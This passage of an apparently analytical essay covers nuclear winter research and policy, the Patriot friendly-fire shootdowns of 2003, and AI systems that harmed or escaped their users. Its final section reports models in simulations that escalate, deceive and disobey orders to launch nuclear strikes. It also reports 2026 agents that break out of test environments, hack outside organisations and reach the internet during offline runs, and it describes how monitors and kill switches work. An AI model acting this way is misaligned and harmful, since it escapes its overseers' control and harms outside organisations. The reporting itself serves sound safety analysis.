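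The most promising evidence may be in the files of the Five, a committee of officials from the main government agencies that prepared arms control decisions for the Politburo. Gorbachev described its work to Mohr and Schepp. If its members discussed the danger to the climate when setting limits on warheads, their papers should show it. To show that the theory influenced the armed forces, researchers would need a General Staff study of what Soviet strikes would do to the Soviet Union's own harvests, and an order that changed targets or warhead numbers as a result. If the files were complete and contained no mention of the subject, it would be very unlikely that the theory shaped the treaties, though the files could not show what Gorbachev privately feared.

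## New climate research and the response of governments, 2007 to 2026

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War. Scouras and colleagues found that scientists published almost nothing significant on it between 1994 and 2006. Interest then revived because India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year, and because scientists studying global warming had built far better climate models.

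In 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues published two papers on a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In their scenario, 100 warheads, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, explode over cities in the two countries. The total yield is about 1.5 megatons, less than 2 per cent of the 100-megaton attack in TTAPS. They calculated that the fires would send about 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world by an average of 1.25°C for several years. If they are right, two countries with small arsenals could damage harvests around the world.

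### Why the smoke lasts

Many 1980s models began with smoke spread through the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it, and followed it for weeks or months. The model Robock used in 2007 extended 80 kilometres up and included an ocean, and his group ran it for ten simulated years. In such models, the sun's heat lifts the soot well above the rain clouds, where it spreads over both hemispheres and sinks slowly.

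Modellers describe how long soot stays in the atmosphere by its e-folding time, the time the amount takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. *Reassessing the "Nuclear Winter" Theory* (Ichimasa 2022), a paper from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, gives 4 to 6.5 years for earlier studies and 8.7 years for a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues. After five years, 29 per cent of the soot is still aloft if the e-folding time is 4 years, compared with 56 per cent if it is 8.7 years.

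After a regional nuclear war, how long the cooling lasted would matter more than how much the sky darkened. If 5 million tons of smoke spread evenly around the globe, it would have an optical depth of about 0.05, based on the National Research Council's 1984 figure of 5.5 square metres per gram, and would block about 5 per cent of direct sunlight. Pure soot blocks more light per gram than mixed smoke, so the loss would be somewhat greater, but the days would still look almost normal. But the oceans would lose heat year after year. In Mills's simulation, the world was 1.1°C cooler in the first year and 1.6°C cooler after five, and the colder sea and extra sea ice kept temperatures below normal for more than 25 years.

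Forest fires give some direct evidence that smoke can rise in this way. In 2017 smoke from fires in British Columbia climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun heated it, according to a 2019 paper in *Science* by Pengfei Yu and colleagues. The Kuwaiti smoke of 1991 stayed below about 6 kilometres. Solar heating may therefore lift smoke a long way, but only after a strong fire has carried it close to the stratosphere.

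Researchers later studied larger wars. In 2019 Toon's group updated the South Asian scenario to allow for growing arsenals. The same year Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated a war in which the United States and Russia used all the weapons they could deploy under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

| Study | War | Soot (million tons) | Calculated effect |
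|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 5 | 1.25°C cooler; 10% less rain and snow |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | The same | 5 | Up to 1.6°C cooler; 20–50% less ozone over populated areas |
| Toon and colleagues, 2019 | India and Pakistan, 250 warheads | 16–36 | 2–5°C cooler; 15–30% less rain and snow |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | United States and Russia | 150 | 7–8°C cooler; 45% less rain and snow |
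| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | United States and Russia, within New START limits | 150 | Similar cooling; summer frost across much of the northern hemisphere |

These temperatures are averages for the whole globe, including the oceans, so the continents would cool more.

Coupe's group ran the 2007 model alongside a newer one with a finer grid and 66 layers reaching 140 kilometres up. The newer model removed the soot faster but produced at least as much cooling in the first few years. The results are good evidence of how the atmosphere would respond to 150 million tons of soot, but both models started with that amount, so the results don't show that a war would produce it.

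Scouras and colleagues consider the 150 million tons of smoke assumed by Coupe's group consistent with Cold War estimates. The totals are consistent, but Coupe's group treated all 150 million tons as black carbon, the part of smoke that absorbs most sunlight, while SCOPE's estimate included only about 30 million tons of pure carbon.

### The effect on harvests

Mills and colleagues estimated that even the smaller South Asian war would shorten growing seasons by 10 to 40 days a year for five years. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues used simulated weather for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tons, to estimate losses of crops and fish. Calories from the main crops fell by an average of about 7 per cent in the five years after the smallest war, and by about 90 per cent three to four years after the largest. They also estimated that a world war could leave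 more than five billion people without enough food, a figure that news reports still repeat, as Gutierrez (2026) did in *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*.

That estimate assumes that international trade in food stops and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. The first assumption is plausible, since governments often ban exports when food is short, but the second may make the estimate too pessimistic. In principle the world could cover a loss of 7 per cent by feeding less grain to animals, though people in poor countries that import their food might still go hungry. No such adjustment could make up for a loss of 90 per cent.

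Nearly all these studies add together the smoke from both sides' weapons, so they do not show how much harm an attacker would do to itself. Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger tried to estimate that harm in 2018. They considered a country that fires 7,000, 1,000 or 100 warheads and suffers no retaliation, and asked whether it could feed itself without imports if world farm output fell by a tenth. They concluded that using more than 100 warheads would do unacceptable damage to the attacker's own society, even on optimistic assumptions. However, how much damage is unacceptable is a matter of judgement, and a government that expected to be destroyed if it held back might accept a great deal of it.

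### The dispute over fires

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied the same 100-warhead war as Mills, using the same climate model. Mills had started with the soot already high in the atmosphere. Reisner's group simulated the fires that would lift it there and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere. In their simulations the climate changed modestly for a few years, and none produced a nuclear winter.

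Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the fire, which Reisner's group had based on a suburban part of Atlanta, was not typical of an attack on crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. They argued that a dense city would have much more fuel and might develop a firestorm, which would send the smoke higher. Reisner's group stood by its result and answered that more fuel would not by itself lift much more soot into the stratosphere.

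The amount of soot depends heavily on how much fuel the targets contain. Toon's group had assumed that each explosion burned 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and had estimated the fuel from population density. A hundred explosions would then burn 1,300 square kilometres, and each square metre would have to produce almost 4 kilograms of soot to reach a total of 5 million tons. If 2 per cent of the fuel turns into soot, a rough calculation gives about 190 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 19 grams per square centimetre. TTAPS assumed 10 grams per square centimetre for city centres. The higher figure is possible in very crowded districts but would be hard to reach as an average over a hundred targets.

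Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore then examined the same war. They also simulated the fires, varying the amount of fuel to see how it affected the height of the smoke. The smoke rose higher than in the Los Alamos study and the climate changed more, but it recovered sooner than in Mills's simulation. Their results support Robock's group on the possibility of global cooling but count against its longest estimates of how long the cooling would last.

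Scouras and colleagues, three physicists, had trouble comparing the studies because key assumptions about fuel and smoke height were sometimes given only in earlier papers. They worried that so few people work on the subject that reviewers may not be independent. They also noticed that experts' views on nuclear winter closely match their views on nuclear weapons. The US agency responsible for nuclear warheads paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies, while the foundation Open Philanthropy supported much of Robock and Toon's recent work. Both funding sources are good reasons to have outsiders check the results, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

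### The National Academies report of June 2025

Congress asked for an outside review in its defence act for 2021. A National Academies committee first examined classified models of the fires and smoke, then assessed the unclassified science. It published its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee left out radioactive fallout and ran no simulations of its own.

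The committee proposed four scenarios for other researchers to use: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. Its largest war therefore has about half as many warheads as recent simulations of an American-Russian war, which used 3,100 to 4,400. The committee also wanted a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities.

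| Stage | What the committee considered uncertain |
|---|---|
| Attack | The number, place and timing of the explosions |
| Fire | How much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, and how fires spread and merge |
| Smoke | The mix of black and organic carbon, and how much rain removes |
| Height | The size and heat of the fires, and how far sunlight then lifts the smoke |
| Climate | How strong and how long the cooling would be in each region and season |
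| Crops and society | How plants would respond to sudden cold, and what people, markets and governments would do |

Uncertainty grows at every stage because each calculation starts with the output of the one before. The National Academies committee considered climate models fairly reliable and saw the largest gaps in knowledge about fires, ecosystems and human behaviour. It pointed out that policy was most needed in the areas that were least understood.

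Its main recommendation was a series of model comparisons, in which several research groups give their models identical inputs so that any difference in the results must come from the models. Climate scientists have done this for decades. For nuclear war, fire modellers would first agree on a low and a high estimate of the smoke, climate modellers would test that whole range, and crop modellers would then test the range of weather that resulted. Such a comparison would have made the dispute between Los Alamos and Robock's group much easier to follow, because each group had made its own assumptions about the fire.

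Before publication, Robock worried that officials would use the report to discredit decades of research, because several members of the American nuclear establishment had told the committee that the environmental effects were overblown. The committee did not endorse that view, but it also gave Robock no estimate of the cooling to cite. A government that wants to wait for better science can cite the report to justify the delay.

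### The UN panel

The United Nations began a separate study. In a committee vote on 1 November 2024, 144 countries supported a resolution by Ireland and New Zealand to set up an independent scientific panel. The full Assembly approved it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). The nuclear-armed states voted as follows:

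| State | Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| France, Russia, United Kingdom | No | No |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | Cast no vote |

France and Britain reportedly lobbied other NATO members to vote no, but none did, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Germany, Italy, Norway and several other allies voted in favour. A British Foreign Office spokesperson said that nuclear war would obviously be devastating and added, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that" (Diaz-Maurin, 2024, *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*). This misses the point of the research, which is to find out how far the devastation would reach, including whether it would reach a country that no warhead had hit.

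China's vote is weak evidence that it takes the danger more seriously. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, told Diaz-Maurin that the vote let China present itself as a more responsible nuclear power and might reduce pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal. He expected no immediate change in Chinese policy, but thought an expert study might eventually offset the military's dominance of a secretive debate.

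The panel has 21 scientists who serve as individuals. They are to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local to planetary scales, from days to decades afterwards. Unlike the National Academies committee, the panel will cover radiation. Its report is due in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

The panel first met on 4 and 5 September 2025 and chose Ana María Cetto as its chair. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb and became one of her deputies, told reporters that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as The Japan Times reported. Critics could use this remark against the panel, because he stated a conclusion before the work had begun and it goes beyond even Xia's worst case. On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York,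 according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The UN also scheduled a session on the panel's work in Geneva for September 2026.

### New work in 2026

In October 2026 Toon lectured at Stanford University on the remaining uncertainties. According to CISAC's announcement, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown together could kill about ten times as many. The announcement adds that scientists can compute deaths from blast and burns fairly easily, but that deaths from environmental change are hard to predict.

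Other work that autumn dealt more with the effects on society than with smoke. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could raise food prices sharply and disrupt water, power and trade far from the explosions. A commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* included famine when it compared nuclear war with 16 other threats to health. According to Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, the commission ranked those two threats highest. In November the scientists' organisation Pugwash published papers from a Stockholm workshop that aimed to connect the science more closely with policy. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduces the papers.

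Damage to trade and finance would strengthen the case that an attacker harms itself, because the damage would begin at once and would not require severe cooling. But it would also make the harm to the attacker harder to measure, because the damage would depend on how markets and governments reacted.

### "Self-assured destruction"

In 2012 Robock and Toon argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an American or Russian nuclear attack could be suicidal even without retaliation, because of its effect on the climate. Sagan had made this argument earlier. Under the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Robock and Toon called the climate danger "self-assured destruction". They thought it would remain after the cuts under New START.

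Their claim is strongest for an attack that burns many cities, and weaker for a first strike on missile silos in open country. Scouras and colleagues wanted future studies to compare attacks on military forces with attacks on cities. Until someone makes that comparison with modern fire models, the claim is a serious possibility for some attacks but not an established result for every first strike.

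Defenders of nuclear deterrence have mostly responded by warning about how adversaries would perceive US concern over environmental damage. In May 2023 Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute that US Strategic Command sponsors, told the National Academies committee that the United States should not give Russia and China the impression that it was too worried about the environment to use its weapons. He said deterrence would suffer if they thought the country was "self-deterred". Robock told Diaz-Maurin that this amounted to pretending the weapons were usable despite the damage they would do to the United States.

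Yeaw raised a real problem, but his argument is about what officials should say in public. It is not a reason against estimating how much harm American weapons would do to American farms, since the government could keep the estimate secret.

Other strategists still reply that nuclear war is already terrible enough to deter anyone. That argument is least convincing when a leader believes that a first strike or good missile defences would prevent most of the retaliation.

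### Whether governments have acted

Scouras and colleagues found no sign that any nuclear-armed state was interested in the new research, including India and Pakistan, even though it described a hypothetical war between them. Congress had held hearings on nuclear winter in the 1980s but held none on the new research, and its request for the National Academies study seemed to reflect the concern of only a few members. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. They also mention unsettled science, the mixing of science with politics, and the lack of any certain remedy other than eliminating most nuclear weapons.

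In their earlier essay, Scouras and colleagues gave two further reasons: one country can do only so much alone, and the side that seems more worried about nuclear winter may be at a disadvantage in a crisis. The first is a weak excuse where self-harm is concerned, because a country chooses its own targets and warheads even though it cannot control the smoke from its enemy's weapons. Faulkner (2026), in *Long Term Consequences and Strategic Reasoning*, slides for British Pugwash, similarly argues that every nuclear-armed state can reduce the risk without waiting for the others. The second reason explains why a government might stay silent, but not why it would leave its plans unchanged.

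Arms control experts were slow to take up the subject too. Ichimasa found no mention of the climate effects in major disarmament reports of 1996, 1999 and 2006, though an international commission discussed them in 2009. He recommended an international body that would include experts from every nuclear-armed state and assess the research as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. The UN panel partly meets this recommendation, but it was set up to produce a single report, and most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it.

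American planning appears to have the same gap as in the 1980s, when target planners counted only blast damage. In 2023 a different National Academies committee found that the Defense Department's models still concentrated on immediate effects and military objectives, which gave only "a partial accounting of the consequences". The committee recommended better research on fires and climate. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, likewise concluded that the wider consequences of nuclear use had remained incidental to policy.

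Published doctrine gives no sign that the new climate research changed military views. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 reserved nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances, and Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 widened the conditions in which it might use them. Neither document treats damage to the country's own climate as a reason for restraint. Secret war plans could differ, but outsiders have found no evidence that they do.

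Governments have not reduced their arsenals to avoid a nuclear winter. By outside estimates, the world had about 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, down from about 70,000 at the Cold War peak. The total was still falling only because the United States and Russia were dismantling old warheads. China had about 600, nearly twice as many as five years earlier, and India and Pakistan had about 350 between them, more than three times the number in the 2007 scenario. These increases show that the research has not persuaded these governments that adding weapons is less worthwhile. Their leaders may still accept the science, since a weapon can be worth owning even if firing it would be disastrous.

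China has built many of its new silos in thinly populated desert, where there is little to burn. A strike on them would therefore produce less smoke and do less harm to the attacker, but there is no evidence that climate research influenced the choice of sites.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Coupe assumed in a 2019 simulation that the two countries kept to the treaty's limits, so a war between them could now involve more warheads than the simulation included.

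## Automated weapons and AI systems that harmed or escaped their users, 2003 to 2026

Nuclear winter has never happened, so governments have had to judge it from calculations, but automated weapons have already killed people on their own side. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

Automated weapons and AI systems can harm their users in three ways. An automated weapon can attack its own side. An AI adviser or agent can make a harmful mistake, for instance by recommending an attack that provokes a wider war. An AI system can also act against its operators' intentions when they cannot promptly correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control. A mistake may do more damage than a brief loss of control, but operators who notice a mistake can still switch the system off.

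Automated weapons have hit their own side in war. AI agents have made errors in ordinary use, but the evidence about AI military advice comes mostly from simulations. The incidents of 2026, which came closest to loss of control, involved systems that were not weapons.

### The Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. Its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show operators the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends coded signals to aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. The armed forces call this exchange identification friend or foe (IFF).

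The Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard's computers would have controlled interceptions at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart.

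Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. The Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance against using automatic mode. But crews used that mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because people could not react fast enough to handle each step of engaging an Iraqi Scud missile. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no accident, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced operators.

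Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a common early stage in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works and become less likely to look for errors. The Army's trust in the Patriot before 2003 fits this description.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

About 60 Patriot units took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Designers had prepared the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

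According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), two British Tornados were returning to a base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired a Patriot missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

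The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army operated it. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending Tornado could fit them. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system rather than to recognise false alarms. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby. They also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used.

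The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, had fired in what they perceived as self-defence, and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes.

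After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had checked again and made it ready. On 2 April a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives one of two accounts of how this happened, summarising Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded it as one. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Because the reports agreed, the operators grew more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

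Hawley writes that the supposed missile was a false track caused by radar interference. An officer at the command centre, wanting the batteries to prepare to fire, told them to bring their launchers to ready. He had forgotten, or did not know, that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor, which had its own seeker, found no missile where the false track had been and homed in on the Hornet.

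According to Central Command's account, people gave a mistaken order, but in Hawley's, nobody at the command centre meant to fire yet. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no discipline was warranted, whereas Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley's version deserves weight because he later studied the accidents for the Army. If he is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first accident helped to cause the second.

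Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. That rate is the better guide to how far anyone should have trusted the system once it had classified a target as hostile. The risk to each pilot is better measured by the two losses in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that the Patriots stopped all nine Iraqi missiles they engaged, though the outside experts who reviewed the evidence counted one as only a probable success.

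### What the armed forces changed

The Air Force, which controlled air defence, reacted most sharply. After the second accident, it forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks this decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles for the Patriots to stop. The restriction is the clearest case in this history of a military service giving up some of a weapon's usefulness because it had harmed its own side. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

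The Army kept Patriot in service and worked on its faults. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" (quoted in Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). By the end of 2004 the Army had added satellite radio links to give units a better picture of the airspace, improved the software that identifies aircraft, and changed its tactics.

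A Defense Science Board (2005) panel, which advised the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It blamed the accidents on poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic operating style that did not suit conditions in Iraq. The IFF problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel recommended more human oversight of major actions. It also wanted the Army to maintain and upgrade its Patriots, which would be the country's main air and missile defence "well into the future".

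Hawley doubts that more human oversight is enough. People are bad at watching for rare errors in a machine that usually works. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, training remained too short, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became expert. An automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. In later tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially in situations they had not rehearsed. Hawley does not oppose automation, however, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm crews who tried to control every shot.

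The accidents did no lasting damage to demand for the Patriot. The US military changed how it used the weapon but kept it, as the British army had done with gas after Loos. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin reached a tentative deal to raise production of the most advanced Patriot missile from about 600 a year to 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Strikes Deal to Triple Output of Patriot Missiles* (2026). Lockheed hopes to reach that capacity by the end of 2030, Breaking Defense (2026) reports.

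That was a reasonable choice if the alternative was to leave troops exposed to missiles. Friendly fire also happens without automation. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter probably shot them down. A fair judgement of an automated weapon would compare its errors with those people would make in the same conditions.

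### Errors by AI advisers and agents

The Patriot of 2003, like older warning systems, followed rules that engineers had written and could inspect. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz uses the case to show the danger of relying on computers for such warnings, though it involved no machine learning.

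Most current AI systems learn from data, and nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two studies of how such systems behave as national leaders. In the first, from 2024, researchers told five language models to act as military or foreign policy decision-makers. Their actions ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model worked out the consequences. All five tended to escalate early, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons.

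The second study, from 2025, tested 12 newer models in simulations. Some took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Disobeying such an order is more serious than giving bad advice. Models that reasoned better were not safer.

These results warn of what can go wrong but do not estimate how often it would. The researchers invented the crises, the models could not check facts as a headquarters would, and developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. A real commander could also reject a machine's advice, as Petrov did, but the Patriot crews show why this may be difficult when people have only a minute to decide and the machine has usually been right.

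Agents working on real tasks have made mistakes too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and tried out internally. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want. Tests before the trial had missed some of these failures. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to design better tests.

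### The incidents of 2026

Other incidents that summer affected outsiders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both cases. In August, Meta reported that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

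In response, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company added that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

It also introduced automatic monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work. This is quick for an investigation, but a program working at computer speed could do a lot in that hour. The monitors also rely partly on what a model writes while it reasons, which research has found does not always describe its aims accurately. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce this problem.

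On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the public internet during a training run that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools. The company said its safety case, the reasoned argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its most advanced training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though noticing a problem may take much longer.

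These incidents were brief and partial losses of control, much less serious than being unable to stop a system at all. The agents did things their developers had not intended, and in the summer they entered other organisations' systems before anyone stopped them, so control had failed for at least that long. But OpenAI was able to stop its September run, and no published account describes a model that prevented its developers from shutting it down.

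Most of the direct damage fell on other organisations. The developers' work was delayed, their reputations suffered and they faced possible penalties. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, and Stanciuc reports that it was preparing formal investigations that could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. In the United States, some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

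### Military policy on human control

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is also meant to reduce failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or mass attacks, as the Patriot often does, are exempt from this review.

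A requirement for human judgement can have little effect in practice. By 2017, air defence units had worked under a similar rule, "positive human control", for about 20 years. Hawley complained that year that nobody had defined it clearly, and that officials thought they had met it if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

Governments have been stricter about nuclear weapons, where they set limits on AI before any accident forced them to. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz sees the US-China agreement as a sign that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

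But the limit covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still allows AI in the systems that collect and sort information beforehand. Fujimoto and Benz point out that an American strategy from 2022 relies on AI to help commanders decide faster, and includes plans to connect nuclear command systems to the wider network. A president might then base the final decision on information that AI had assembled.

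The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both are civilian documents. They show that Chinese officials recognise the danger, but not how the Chinese armed forces weigh it against the advantages of AI.

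International rules are still at an early stage. Horowitz notes that 60 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and proposes an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

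### Official estimates of AI's worth

None of the military inquiries, policies and statements described here concludes that AI or automation is less valuable because a system harmed or escaped its user. The Air Force came closest by limiting when crews could fire the Patriot, but it did not question the need for the weapon. The companies that paused training in 2026 were civilian developers, and they too planned to resume once they had better safeguards.

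Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue that conspicuous failures of early systems can dampen military enthusiasm and slow or stop development. They also describe American military AI projects that officials cancelled or cut back, such as parts of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme that began in the 1980s. But officials cut those projects because they fell short of their goals, not because they harmed their users. A military gives up little by abandoning a weapon that does not work, whereas the Patriot worked well enough against missiles for the Army to tolerate its mistakes.

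The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. In December 2026 DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo about a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring together the Pentagon's work on drones and should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo is dated 30 November, two months after OpenAI's September pause. Officials may have seen no connection between the new command and the pause, since a drone that follows narrow instructions is very different from a research model that can write and run its own programs.

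## Whether evidence of self-harm would lower the military value of AI

Sagan argued that a nuclear first strike would ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back. Some writers on AI have similarly argued that a country would harm itself, whatever its rivals did, if it won the race to build the most powerful systems but could not control them. If these writers are right, a government could stay out of the race purely out of self-interest.

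Armed forces kept both poison gas and the Patriot after these weapons had harmed their own side, which gives little reason to expect that evidence of self-harm would lower the military value of AI. But AI differs from those weapons and from nuclear weapons, and some of the differences make restraint more likely.

### The case for restraint

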